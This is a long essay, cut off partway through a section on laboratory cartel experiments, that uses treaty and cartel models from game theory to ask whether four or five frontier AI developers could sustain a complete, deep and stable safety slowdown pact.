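# Whether the small number of frontier AI developers escapes the small-coalition paradox

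## The small-coalition paradox and why the number of players matters

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Suppose there are five or six, and each would gain more from a lower risk of catastrophe than it would lose by slowing down along with the rest. All of them would be better off if they all slowed down, but each would do better still if it carried on while the others slowed down. Game theorists have long studied problems like this, often about countries and pollution, and much of their work arrives at the small-coalition paradox: agreements that hold without an outside enforcer tend to have few members, and those with many members tend to achieve little. The paradox is most severe when there are many players. There are few at the frontier of AI, so it is an open question how far the paradox applies to them.

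The companies' own staff have described the dilemma. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. They wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Two months later, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a single Saturday (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In theory, any of them could have slowed down at any time (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*), but the proposals on the table all relied on the rivals moving together.

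In late 2026 the frontier developers, the companies at or near the highest capability available, are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, with Meta a plausible fifth. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are some months behind. The cost of computing power is a major reason the list is so short.

### Safety as a public good

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped provide it. If one developer spends six months making sure its new model cannot run out of control, its rivals are safer too, and the developer cannot withhold that safety from them or charge them for it. A rival that benefits without doing safety work of its own is free-riding.

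*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a race in which the first company to finish takes the largest prize. A company that cuts its safety work moves faster, which improves its own expected place and worsens everyone else's, so the others have a reason to cut theirs too. Once they all have, their relative positions are roughly unchanged, but their systems are riskier. The paper lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, little harm from cooperating when others cheat, little advantage from cheating when others cooperate, and large shared losses if everyone cheats. The number of companies is not on the list, though it may well affect several of these conditions.

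The comparison with a textbook public good such as clean air is imperfect. For one thing, a careless developer also harms itself. A disaster big enough to reach the company and its customers is partly the company's own problem, Askell and colleagues note, although the company may still give it too little weight, and no company can pay out more than it owns. So some safety work would happen with no agreement at all. Pulling the other way is the private prize for being first. A developer that ignores a slowdown saves the cost of caution and may also walk off with the customers, the scarce chips and the best researchers. (How big that prize is remains unclear. Askell and colleagues concede that late movers often do better.)

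In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson distinguishes "inclusive" goods from "exclusive" ones. A newcomer can enjoy an inclusive good while taking little or nothing from anyone else. An exclusive good is like a cartel's high price, where the members lose whatever an outsider sells at that price. A slowdown involves both kinds, since a lower risk of catastrophe is inclusive and a share of the AI market is exclusive. The exclusive good is a problem for an incomplete slowdown because, Olson argued, a single holdout in an exclusive group can often take the whole benefit for itself. Such groups therefore need nearly everyone to join, which tempts each member to hold out for better terms.

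### The vocabulary, with a wet meadow

Olson quotes David Hume's example of neighbours draining a meadow, and a version with numbers is enough to define the terms.

Six households share a meadow. Digging a ditch costs a household $40 in lost work, and each ditch makes the meadow worth $15 more to each household. No household digs alone, because it would lose $40 to gain $15. If all six dig, each household gains $90 from the six ditches and loses $40 in work, for a net gain of $50. An agreement to dig is called a pact, the households that join it are its members, and a pact that every household has joined is a grand coalition.

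If one household dropped out, the other five would still dig, because five ditches are worth $75 to each of them. The household that left would also get $75, without digging, compared with $50 if it had dug. A pact is internally stable when no member would gain by leaving, given what the rest would then do, so this pact is not internally stable. The fifth household would then have the same incentive to leave, and after it the fourth.

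In a pact of three, a digger no longer gains by leaving. Each spends $40 and gets $45, a net gain of only $5. But if one left, the other two would each be paying $40 for $30 and would give up, so the leaver would get nothing. The pact is therefore internally stable. It is also externally stable, meaning that no outsider would gain by joining. A fourth digger would net $20, less than the $45 it already gets by watching. A pact that is stable in both ways is self-enforcing, because the members' own interests hold it together and nobody has to compel them.

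If only three households had shared the meadow, the same $15 would have produced a grand coalition. Hume made roughly this point. He thought two neighbours could manage the job because each sees that the whole project will fail if he doesn't do his part, whereas among a thousand, each looks for an excuse to leave the work to others.

If there are again six households, but each ditch is worth only $7 to each of them, five ditches no longer repay the diggers. If any one household left, the others would stop digging, so all six stay in and each gains $2.

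The depth of a pact is how much more its members do under it than they would have done without it. If every household would have cut a shallow gutter for its own benefit anyway, a pact to cut shallow gutters has no depth, no matter how many households sign it.

Companies do not always have to meet the demanding standard of self-enforcement. Where the law allows firms to cooperate, they can sign a contract that a court will enforce, as *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) notes. Where the law forbids cooperation, they may be unable even to negotiate openly. States have no court that can compel them, which is why the theory developed around treaties. AI developers are in much the same position as states if they have no enforceable contract, or have one that binds only the companies in a single country.

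### Where the paradox came from

Olson argued that people in a large group mostly will not act on a shared interest unless someone forces them or rewards them separately, whereas social scientists before him had commonly assumed that they would. Each contributor bears the full burden of their contribution but receives only a share of the benefit, and that share shrinks as the group grows. He sorted groups by how much a single member's contribution matters. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough to supply some of the good alone. In a "latent" group, nobody would notice whether a given member helped. In an "intermediate" group, no member would supply all of the good alone, but each would notice if another shirked. Five or six AI developers look most like an intermediate group, at least for the part of safety that none of them would provide alone, and Olson declined to predict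 whether such a group would obtain the good. He added that even small groups usually supply too little, and that the member with the most to gain carries more than its share of the burden.

The stability tests came from the study of cartels. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, asked how many sellers would stay in a group that cuts output to hold up the price. Sellers outside the group get the high price without cutting output, so they always earn more than members. Even so, some stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite, because a firm that leaves lowers the price it would receive as an outsider. In their worked example, the stable cartel has exactly three members in any industry of four or more firms.

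In the early 1990s, environmental economists applied this reasoning to countries instead of firms. *International environment conventions* (Hoel, 1992) studies treaties that cut every member's emissions by the same percentage and finds that some countries join and others do not. *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1991) finds that stable coalitions exist but are small. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concludes from two different models that treaties can do little when many countries share the resource. *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model* (Kováč and Schmidt, 2019) credits Kolstad and Toman with coining the label "Paradox of International Agreements" in 2005.

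The paradox makes two claims, and they need separate evidence.

First, stable pacts are small. *The economics of international agreements* (Barrett 1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives an example in which ten identical countries can cut pollution but only three sign a treaty. The treaty raises the total benefit to all ten from 38,000 units to 57,200. Full cooperation would have raised it to 200,000, so the treaty captures about an eighth of the possible gain. *Modesty pays* (Finus 2004), a survey of models of this type, reports that across a large set of payoff functions, few countries sign and the improvement is marginal.

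The second claim is that large pacts form when cooperation would add little. Another example in the FAO report concerns rich countries paying for conservation in poor ones. With one set of costs, twenty donors would gain 182 units by cooperating fully instead of each paying only what is best for itself, but at most three donors could sustain full cooperation. If conservation were a hundred times cheaper, as many as 23 donors could sustain full cooperation, but twenty donors would gain only 0.2 units from it because they would have paid for nearly all of the conservation without an agreement.

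A treaty may have little to add even when the stakes are enormous. Barrett's example of a near-universal treaty that works is the Montreal Protocol, which phases out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Barrett argues that the benefit of a ban was so large next to its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one whatever the others did. The treaty still had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries outside it. An AI safety rule that every developer would follow for its own protection could attract every signature in the same way. In the meadow with $7 ditches, a large pact achieves little for a different reason. Its members do change what they do, but the change is barely worth its cost.

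The number of players matters because it determines how severely the remaining members can credibly punish a member that leaves. When one of 150 countries leaves a treaty, the others are barely worse off, so it makes sense for them to relax their own efforts only slightly, which is too little to deter anyone from leaving. When one of five leaves, the other four may find the effort no longer worthwhile, as the two remaining diggers did. Barrett was pessimistic about agreements among many countries, but he wrote in the 1995 report that when only a few share a resource, an effective agreement can hold and may raise well-being considerably.

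That sentence of Barrett's is the best reason in this early literature for hope about AI, but how many players count as "few" depends on the payoffs. His 1998 paper shows that, depending on the problem, three countries can be too many to sustain full cooperation or 200 can be few enough. Economists also dispute the pessimism about cooperation. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasted the "small stable coalitions" thesis with a rival thesis, from a different branch of game theory, that a grand coalition can be stable. Kováč and Schmidt find that large and worthwhile pacts can hold if a defection makes everyone renegotiate instead of leaving a slightly smaller pact in force.

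### What would count as an escape

A safety pact among frontier developers would escape the paradox if it were nearly complete, deep and stable at the same time. A pact with only two of these properties is compatible with the paradox. Three cautious companies out of six could keep a demanding pact going for years, as the theory predicts. All six could keep a pact that requires only what they already do. All six could also announce a severe slowdown that lasts until one of them sees an advantage in leaving.

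A complete coalition probably matters more for AI than for pollution. If only half the polluters cut their emissions, they still achieve roughly half the benefit, but one reckless AI developer may be enough to cause the catastrophe that the others are trying to avoid. A nearly complete coalition can therefore leave out one or two developers at most, and even that depends on how capable they are and whether they speed up when the members slow down.

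Depth is the hardest of the three to observe. Almost every country signed the 1992 convention on biological diversity. In an FAO report, Barrett notes that this could mean either that the countries had agreed to cooperate almost fully or that they had written down what each was going to do anyway. To tell which, we need some idea of what the signatories would have done without the agreement. For an AI company, that means knowing how much testing it would have paid for, and how long it would have waited before its next training run, if no rival had promised anything.

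## The standard treaty game with three to ten developers

Economists can use a model to calculate how much signatories would have done without an agreement, which they cannot observe. Most have used one simple game, in which countries choose how much pollution to cut. The algebra is the same if developers choose how much safety to supply.

### Why at most three developers sign

Suppose there are N identical developers. Each chooses an amount of safety effort, q, at a cost of q²/2, so every extra unit costs more than the last. Every developer gains Q, the sum of all N developers' efforts, so each one's payoff is Q − q²/2.

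In the first stage of the game, each developer decides whether to join a pact. In the second, the members choose the efforts that maximize their combined payoff, while each outsider maximizes its own payoff. Members are assumed to keep their word, so the only question is whether a member would have done better by not signing.

In the second stage, an outsider gains 1 from each extra unit of effort, which costs it about q when it already supplies q, so it stops at q = 1. In a pact of k developers, each extra unit gives the members a combined gain of k, so each member supplies k. Total effort is then k² from the members plus N − k from the outsiders.

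Now compare what a member gets by staying and by leaving:

- If it stays, it gets k² + (N − k) − k²/2.
- If it leaves, k − 1 members remain, and each cuts its effort to k − 1. The leaver supplies 1, like any outsider, and gets (k − 1)² + (N − k + 1) − 1/2.

It stays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. N cancels out, which leaves k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0, or (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0. This holds only for k from 1 to 3, so at most three developers sign, however many are in the industry. Barrett's FAO report derives the same limit for countries.

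A member that leaves a pact of five saves 12 in costs and loses 8 in safety. Half of that loss comes from its own reduced effort, and the other half is the punishment, because each of the four remaining members supplies one unit less. In a pact of four the leaver saves 7.5 and loses 6, and in a pact of three it saves 4 and loses 4. The saving grows roughly with the square of the pact's size, while the loss grows only in proportion to it, so a member gains by leaving any pact larger than three.

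In a pact of three, each member is exactly indifferent between staying and leaving, and economists usually assume that it stays. But any small drawback to membership would reduce the pact to two members.

The result also depends on what a leaver expects the others to do. With five developers and no pact, each gets 4.5. If all five sign, each gets 12.5, but a developer that leaves gets 16.5 because the other four carry on at a slightly lower level. If its departure made the others abandon the pact, it would get only 4.5 and would never leave. The grand coalition that Tulkens defended relies on a threat of this kind. But the four would be giving up 9 each to receive 4.5, so the leaver has good reason to doubt them. (Far-sighted members and minimum-participation clauses are two ways of changing that expectation.)

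### How much a pact of three secures

The table below is an original calculation from this game. The "possible gain" is how much all developers' combined payoff would rise if everyone cooperated fully instead of acting alone. *Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) gives a general formula for the last column, 12(N − 2) / [N(N − 1)²], which produces the same shares.

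| Developers (N) | Total safety, no pact | Total safety, pact of three | Total safety, all cooperate | Share of possible gain secured by three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 67% |
| 5 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 45% |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 36 | 32% |
| 8 | 8 | 14 | 64 | 18% |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 100 | 12% |
| 100 | 100 | 106 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

Together, the three members add six units of safety regardless of how many developers there are. That is a large share of the possible gain when there are four or five developers, but a tiny share when there are a hundred players. The pessimism about climate treaties therefore does not fully apply to frontier AI.

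Still, the share falls fastest in the range that includes the number of frontier developers. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI are the only players, a pact of three secures two-thirds of the possible gain. If Meta counts as a fifth, it secures less than half. Adding Meta raises the pact's total gain from 12 to 18, because a fifth developer benefits from the extra safety, but it raises the gain from full cooperation from 18 to 40.

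With five developers, the pact also benefits outsiders more than members. Each of the three members gains 2 and each of the two outsiders gains 6, so the outsiders take two-thirds of the total. The third member is indifferent between signing and staying out. If it stays out and only two sign, the pact's share of the gain from full cooperation drops to 50% with three developers, 17.5% with five and 4% with ten.

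Cheaper safety work would not change these percentages. Karp and Simon show that when the cost of effort falls across the board, members contribute more, but the number of signatories stays at three and they secure the same share of a larger possible gain.

The table probably overstates how well partial pacts work, because the game adds all developers' efforts together. That assumption suits safety research that every developer can use, but not a risk that one reckless developer can create alone.

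### When safety is all or nothing

Some measures are all-or-nothing. For example, a developer either finishes a set of tests before its next training run or starts the run without them. The meadow example, with its $40 ditches, was a game of this kind, and it leads to a different conclusion about small groups.

When a developer takes the measure, it bears a cost c and every developer gains a benefit b. Since b is less than c, no developer acts alone. The members of a pact of k developers act only if kb is at least c. As in the meadow, any members beyond that minimum will drop out, so the stable size is the smallest whole number at or above c/b.

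With five developers and b = 1, all five sign if the cost is 4.5. Each gains 0.5, and if one left, the other four would each bear a cost of 4.5 for a benefit of 4, so they would stop cooperating. If the cost is 1.5, only two sign. They also gain 0.5 each, while the three outsiders, who bear no cost, gain 2 each.

| Cost of the measure | Signers out of five | Total gain from the pact | Possible gain | Share secured |
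|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 7 | 17.5 | 40% |
| 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 60% |
| 3.5 | 4 | 6 | 7.5 | 80% |
| 4.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100% |

The small-coalition paradox arises here with only five players, so having few players is not enough to escape it. The pact of all five secures the entire available gain, but that gain is smaller than what the pact of two achieves in the first row.

They do help, though, and we can calculate by how much. A pact of all N developers is stable only if N − 1 of them would not act, so c must be more than (N − 1)b. Each member's net gain, Nb − c, is then less than b, and therefore less than 1/(N − 1) of its cost. Three developers in a stable complete pact could each earn a net return of up to 50% on their costs, and five could earn up to 25%. For 200 countries, the limit is about 0.5%.

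Lowering the cost of safety can reduce the total gain in this version. Suppose the cost falls from 2.1 to 1.9. At 2.1, three developers sign and the five together gain 8.7. At 1.9, two are enough, so the third leaves and the total gain drops to 6.2. Karp and Simon describe the general pattern as saw-toothed, because the gain falls as the cost rises and then jumps whenever the pact needs another member.

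The game does not determine which developers sign. Each would prefer that the others sign but would sign itself rather than see the pact fail, so this is a game of chicken. Barrett points out that if they had to decide in a fixed order, the first to choose would refuse and the last would be left to sign. With a cost of 1.5, the first three of five developers would stay out. A developer therefore gains by announcing early and firmly that it will not take part.

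### Three can be too many and 200 can be few

*A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1999) uses a slightly more general version of the all-or-nothing game. Two examples show why the number of players that counts as "few" varies so widely.

If b = 3 and c = 4, two players already gain by acting, since each receives 6 at a cost of 4. A third has no reason to sign, because it receives 6 without acting and a complete pact would give each of the three a net gain of only 5. If b = 1 and c = 149, 150 players can sustain full cooperation, each with a net gain of 1. Whether a group is small enough to cooperate fully therefore depends on how close the cost of acting is to the benefit each player receives when everyone acts.

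Developers face this choice repeatedly, because they release models year after year and each can respond to what the others did last time. In a repeated game, players can threaten to stop cooperating forever if anyone cheats. Barrett calculates in his FAO report that, for this threat to work in the standard game with smooth effort, a player must value the next period at least half as much as the present one. That condition is the same for any number of players, so on this reasoning five developers, or fifty, could sustain full cooperation.

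Barrett rejects the threat because nobody would want to carry it out. Once a player had cheated, every player, including the innocent ones, would do better to forgive and start again. Everyone can see this in advance, so the threat does not deter. Barrett therefore allows only strategies whose punishments the punishers prefer to forgiveness. In the best of these, called Getting-Even, a player that has cheated for one period must then cooperate for one period while the others do not.

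With five developers, b = 1 and c = 4.5, the four punishers get 1 each during the rest period, compared with 0.5 if they resume cooperation at once, so they prefer to punish and the complete pact holds. With c = 1.5, they still get 1 from punishing but would get 3.5 from resuming cooperation, so they don't punish and the pact of five fails. The repeated game therefore gives the same result as the one-off game. Barrett's proof applies to extremely patient players in a game that never ends. A race in which one developer might pull decisively ahead is less favourable to a pact.

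The argument assumes that the players can meet and agree to forgive. Barrett concedes that this is less convincing for firms that the law forbids to negotiate openly. If such firms cannot talk, they may find it harder to make a pact, but also harder to call off a punishment.

### When outsiders respond

So far, each extra unit of safety has been worth as much as the last, so outsiders have supplied the same amount whatever the pact did. If extra safety becomes less valuable as the total grows, outsiders do less when members do more. This effect, called leakage, lowers the limit on the pact's size. Eichner and Pethig (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade*, summarise earlier findings that three countries sign when each unit of pollution does the same damage, and two sign when each unit does more damage than the last.

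A pact can lead developers outside it to do less, as an example with three developers shows. Each gains 24Q − Q²/2 from total safety effort Q and loses 3q²/2 from its own effort q. Without a pact, each supplies 4 units of effort. If two of them form a pact, they each raise their effort to 6, and the outsider cuts its effort from 4 to 3.

If all three developers sign, each supplies 6 units and gets a payoff of 216. A developer that leaves gets 234, because it cuts its own effort while the other two keep supplying 6 each. Those two have a reason to supply less, since their coalition has one fewer member to benefit. But they also have a reason to supply more, since the leaver's cut makes each remaining unit more valuable. In this example the two effects cancel exactly, so the remaining members don't punish the leaver by supplying less.

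So the best row of the earlier table, in which three developers out of three sign, depends on the absence of leakage and on the shape of the costs. Karp and Simon prove that even without leakage, at most two sign if the cost of each further unit rises at an increasing rate. A frontier with only two developers would avoid both problems, but the actual one has at least four. The game also leaves out the possibility that an outsider in the AI race might respond by speeding up, which is worse than relaxing its own safety work.

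### Members who move first

A pact does better if its members can commit before outsiders choose. In Barrett's 1994 simulations, pacts that moved first had anywhere from two members to every country in the game, depending on the payoffs.

Moving first helps because a pact can then do less itself, knowing that outsiders will make up part of the difference. The smaller the pact, the more outsiders it can lean on. When a member leaves, the rest therefore cut back more sharply than they would have done otherwise, and the leaver has more to lose. (In the standard game, where outsiders supply 1 regardless, moving first makes no difference.)

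Other economists doubted the simulations because some of the large pacts required countries to cut more pollution than they produced. Sartzetakis and Diamantoudi (2002), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, solved the model with algebra and found that with five or more countries, only two, three or four sign. Rubio and Ulph (2006), in *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited*, objected that such work excluded every case in which a country would reach zero emissions. They allowed countries to reach zero but not go below it, and Barrett's main results still held, including the large pacts. For an AI developer, the equivalent of zero emissions is to stop training altogether.

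Even if the pessimistic answer is right and only four parties sign a treaty, they would make up 80% of a group of five frontier developers, compared with 2% of 200 countries.

The difficulty is that these pacts may achieve little. Sartzetakis and Diamantoudi report that members of a stable pact end up close to the lowest payoff that members get in a pact of any size. Eichner and Pethig add international trade to the model, which allows larger pacts, and find that total emissions are only slightly lower than with no agreement, however many countries sign. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza explain why in *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*. Large pacts form when cutting pollution is cheap, but in that case each country would have made much the same cuts alone. When cuts are expensive and the damage is severe, a large pact would again need emissions below zero.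 A group of leading developers that publicly commits first might therefore attract the rest, but mostly to measures they were inclined to take anyway.

### When further effort becomes cheap

The limit of three does not always hold. In his FAO report, Barrett models four combinations of costs and benefits and finds stable pacts of every size, from no members to full participation, though full participation is stable only where cooperation adds little. Karp and Simon found conditions under which a pact with full participation is stable and also produces large gains.

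The decision to join has two parts. A joiner first has to raise its effort to the level of the existing members, at a net loss to itself. The enlarged pact then raises its effort a little further, and the joiner gains from that. In the standard game this gain is half a unit whatever the size of the pact, while the loss grows as the pact does. A large pact therefore needs this gain to be large too, which requires all members to do much more when one joins and much less when one leaves.

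This happens if the cost of each extra unit of effort rises more slowly beyond a certain point. Suppose the standard game has five developers, and once a developer's effort passes 4 units, the cost of each further unit rises only a ninth as fast as before. If all five sign, each supplies 13 units. If one leaves, the other four drop back to 4 units each, which is just enough of a punishment to keep everyone in. With all five in the pact, each developer's payoff is 16.5, compared with 4.5 without a pact.

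Karp and Simon also show that a choice between two measures can have the same effect. Their example is electricity, where a country can replace coal with gas or, at greater expense, with solar power. Suppose there are five developers, and a modest measure costs the developer that adopts it 0.5 and gives each of the five 0.3, while a thorough one costs 3.4 and gives each of them 1. With all five in the pact, the thorough measure gives members the most, and each gains 1.6. If one leaves, the remaining four would gain 0.6 each by keeping the thorough measure and 0.7 each by switching to the modest one. They therefore switch, and the leaver gets 1.2, less than the 1.6 it would have gained by staying.

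Without the modest measure, the four remaining members would have kept the thorough one, the one that left would have gained 4 without contributing, and the pact would have shrunk to four members. A weaker fallback can hold a strong agreement together because the remaining members would really switch to it if one left.

This outcome escapes the paradox because the pact is complete, deep and stable. In the example, however, it works only if the thorough measure costs between about 3.3 and 3.8. A pact of two developers taking the modest measure is also stable, so the five might settle there instead of reaching the better outcome. Karp and Simon warn that small changes in the numbers can determine whether a large pact holds.

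A reply from the University of Rostock, *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (2019), accepts that such pacts can be stable but argues that they achieve very little unless every country joins. Each new member must lead all the others to multiply their effort, so a pact that still lacks many members does far less than full cooperation would require. In one of its examples, 23 countries out of 100 form a stable pact, and each does a fraction of its ideal share that has 65 zeros after the decimal point.

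The objection is much weaker when there are few players. By the same formula, if four of five developers join a pact, each member does up to about a third of what it would do if all five joined, which is poor but not negligible. The objection also does not apply to a pact that all five join. Full participation is out of reach for most global treaties but at least conceivable here.

### Unequal developers

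Assuming identical players simplifies the algebra but leaves out a serious obstacle. Frontier developers differ in how much they believe they would gain from lower risk, so a pact that maximises the members' combined payoff can leave one of them worse off.

In the standard game with three developers, a complete pact just holds. In a variation with the same costs, one developer values each unit of safety at 1.5, the second at 1 and the third at 0.5. The combined value is still 3, so each developer must still supply 3 units under a complete pact. The first developer's payoff is now 9, the second's is 4.5 and the third's is zero. The third's payoff would be 1.375 with no pact and 2.625 if it let the other two go ahead without it.

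So it leaves, and the remaining pact of two also fails, because the second developer is slightly better off with no agreement than in a pact with only the first. The other possible pairs fail as well. The three unequal developers therefore secure none of the gain that three equal developers could secure in full. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, report the same kind of effect in their model, where differences among countries can destabilize a pact that would have been stable among equals.

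Compensation can fix this. The first developer gets 9 in the complete pact and would get 5.625 by leaving, so it can give up as much as 3.375 to preserve the pact. The third developer needs at least 2.625 to stay. A payment of 3, in money, computing power or anything else the third developer wants, leaves both better off inside the pact than outside it.

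## Cartels of two to ten sellers

Economists built the treaty game for countries, but AI developers are companies. When rival companies have agreed to hold back, they have mostly done so to raise prices. In a cartel, each seller sells less than it would like so that all of them can charge more. Much more is known about cartels than about safety pacts, because cartels have left court records and economists have recreated them in the laboratory.

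Both have the weakness that outsiders profit from the members' restraint. In their study of cartels, d'Aspremont and colleagues quote the economist George Stigler's 1950 observation that someone promoting a merger can expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

A cartel profits at its customers' expense, whereas a safety pact lowers the risk of catastrophe for customers too, although they wait longer for better models. A cartel's profit also has to be divided, so each seller's share shrinks as the number of sellers grows, while a lower risk is worth as much to each of ten developers as to each of three. Evidence from cartels therefore probably makes large groups look less promising than they would be for safety alone. It is a better guide to the part of a slowdown that concerns market share, which Olson would have called an exclusive good.

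Cartels also have to operate in secret, because customers and courts oppose them. A safety pact could publish its terms and invite inspectors, though competition law may still be an obstacle. But a developer that cheats on a slowdown may gain a permanent lead, while a seller that cheats on a cartel usually gains some extra sales until the others notice.

### Four are few and six are many

In *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition* (1973), Reinhard Selten calculated exactly how few sellers there must be for all of them to join a cartel. In his model, each seller first decides whether to take part in cartel talks, without knowing what the others have decided. Those that take part then propose quotas, which are upper limits on how much each may sell, and a set of quotas becomes binding if everyone it covers has proposed it. Finally, all the sellers choose how much to sell. Sellers can stay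 out of the cartel, but members cannot exceed their quotas.

The sellers are identical, and the price falls steadily as they sell more. Suppose a monopolist would earn $100 million a year. (The dollar figures are rescaled from Selten's.) If all n sellers join the cartel, each earns an equal share of that profit, $100 million divided by n.

A seller that stays out of the cartel while all the others join earns $25 million, however many sellers there are. The cartel still sells as much as a monopolist would, and the outsider does best by selling half that amount. This extra output halves the profit on each unit, so the outsider earns a quarter of a monopolist's profit.

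With three sellers, joining pays $33 million and staying out pays $25 million, so all three join. With four, both pay $25 million if the other three join. The tie breaks in favour of joining, because a seller cannot be sure that the others will join, and joining is never worse and pays more if one of them stays out. In that case the seller earns $16.7 million by joining, whereas a second absentee would make the cartel useless and leave everyone with $16 million.

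With five sellers, each member of the full cartel earns $20 million but could earn $25 million by staying out, so the full cartel fails. Each member earns $16.7 million with six sellers and $10 million with ten, while an outsider would still earn $25 million.

The outcome depends on whether the sellers can settle who stays outside. Selten assumed that identical sellers all behave the same way, so with five sellers, each joins with a probability of 53%. All five then join about 4% of the time, and exactly four join about 18% of the time. Three members are too few to gain anything, so a working cartel forms in 22% of cases. With six or seven sellers, the figure is about 1%, and with ten or more, below 0.01%.

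Suppose, though, that four of the five sellers are in the cartel. Each member earns $12.5 million and the outsider earns $25 million. If a second seller left, the remaining three would have no reason to limit their sales, because a cartel of three would choose to sell the same total as three independent competitors. All five sellers would then earn $11.1 million, less than a member earns in the cartel of four, so no member leaves. Such stable cartels exist for every number of sellers above four, and they always contain more than half the industry (four of six, five of eight or six of ten, for example). Selten set them aside because no seller has more reason than another to accept a member's lower profit.

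That objection is weaker for AI developers, who can make public announcements and are not identical. A pact of four out of five would count as nearly complete, but a pact of four out of six, the best six sellers can do in this game, would not.

With four frontier developers, or five counting Meta, the AI frontier is almost exactly on Selten's dividing line. The match doesn't mean much, because the line comes from one particular market with a straight-line demand curve and constant costs. Selten thought that most markets would have some such line but that it need not fall at five.

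### When outsiders sell all they can

Selten's outsider limits its sales a little because selling more would lower the price. Outsiders are less restrained in d'Aspremont and colleagues' model, where the cartel sets the price and each outsider keeps selling until the cost of making one more unit equals that price.

Some cartel is always both internally and externally stable. The proof starts with a cartel of one and lets outsiders join one at a time for as long as joining is profitable. This process must stop, at the latest when no outsiders are left, and the resulting cartel is stable in both senses.

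The table is an original calculation from their worked example, in which the stable cartel never has more than three members. It shows how much a seller's profit changes when the seller leaves an industry-wide cartel, and how much of that cartel's extra profit the industry gets with a cartel of three.

| Sellers | Change in profit from leaving a full cartel | Share of possible extra profit secured by three |
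|---|---|---|
| 3 | −5.1% | 100% |
| 4 | +1.6% | 63% |
| 5 | +6.3% | 43% |
| 6 | +9.8% | 31% |
| 10 | +17.9% | 12% |

The last column, which shows the value of a partial pact, is almost the same as in the standard treaty game. This is reassuring because the two games have different payoffs.

The middle column is more encouraging, because a cartel of all four sellers fails the test only narrowly. A seller that leaves gains 1.6%, which a modest fine or some embarrassment in front of customers and staff could easily outweigh. In Selten's game, the fourth seller is exactly indifferent between staying and leaving. Both models therefore place four sellers at the edge of full cooperation, and in both the temptation to leave grows with each additional seller. With ten sellers, it would take a serious penalty to keep everyone in.

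### How much the future has to matter

Real cartels cannot make their quotas binding, so they also have to stop members from cheating. In the usual theory, they do this with the same threat as in the repeated treaty game: if anyone cheats, all members compete from then on.

Whether this threat works depends on how much a seller earns per period while everyone keeps to the agreement, in the period when it cheats, and after competition returns. The table gives these amounts for the same market as before, where the whole industry can earn $100 million per period.

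| Sellers | Keeping to the agreement ($m) | Cheating for one period ($m) | Competing afterwards ($m) | Weight needed on the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 44.4 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 44.4 | 25.0 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 39.1 | 16.0 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 36.0 | 11.1 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 34.0 | 8.2 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 30.3 | 3.3 | 0.75 |

The weight on the future is how much a dollar in the next period is worth to the seller now. At a weight of 0.61, a dollar next period is worth 61 cents, and a dollar in the period after that is worth 37 cents. A dollar in every period after this one is worth about $1.56 in total. One of four sellers gains $14.1 million by cheating and loses $9 million in every later period. At this weight, those losses are worth about $14.1 million now (1.56 times 9), which equals the gain, so cheating is profitable at any lower weight.

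For n equal sellers that compete by choosing quantities, the weight must be at least (n + 1)² / (n² + 6n + 1). The denominator equals (n + 1)² + 4n, where (n + 1)² is proportional to the gain from cheating once and 4n to the loss in each later period. For two sellers, the ratio of gain to loss is 9 to 8, so the gain is only slightly larger than one period's loss. For ten, it is 121 to 40, so the punishment has to last for several periods before it outweighs the gain.

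Davies and Olczak (2008), in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, summarise why collusion is harder with more sellers. Each seller gets a smaller share of the cartel's profit, so it can gain more by taking customers from the others and has less to lose when the cartel ends.

None of these weights is demanding by ordinary business standards. A company that discounts next year's profit by 10% has a weight of about 0.91, which is enough for more than thirty sellers if cheating comes to light within a year. But the weight must also reflect the chance that there will be no next period. If developers think there is a one-in-three chance that someone wins the AI race outright before the others can detect cheating and respond, the weight is at most 0.67, which is just enough for five sellers and slightly too low for six. The weight may be lower still, since a developer might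 cheat in order to win the race.

In the repeated treaty game, by contrast, the required weight is one half for any number of players, because nobody has to divide the benefit. With five players, a cheat gains 8 once and then loses 8 in every later period. With ten players, both figures are 40.5. Adding developers therefore need not make cheating harder to deter, to the extent that a pact produces safety that everyone shares. The cartel formula is the better guide to the extent that the pact protects market shares.

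Barrett's objection to endless punishment applies to cartels too, because all the sellers would earn more by forgiving a cheat than by competing forever.

### Laboratory markets

In a typical experiment, students act as sellers. They choose prices or quantities over many rounds against the same rivals and are paid according to their profits.

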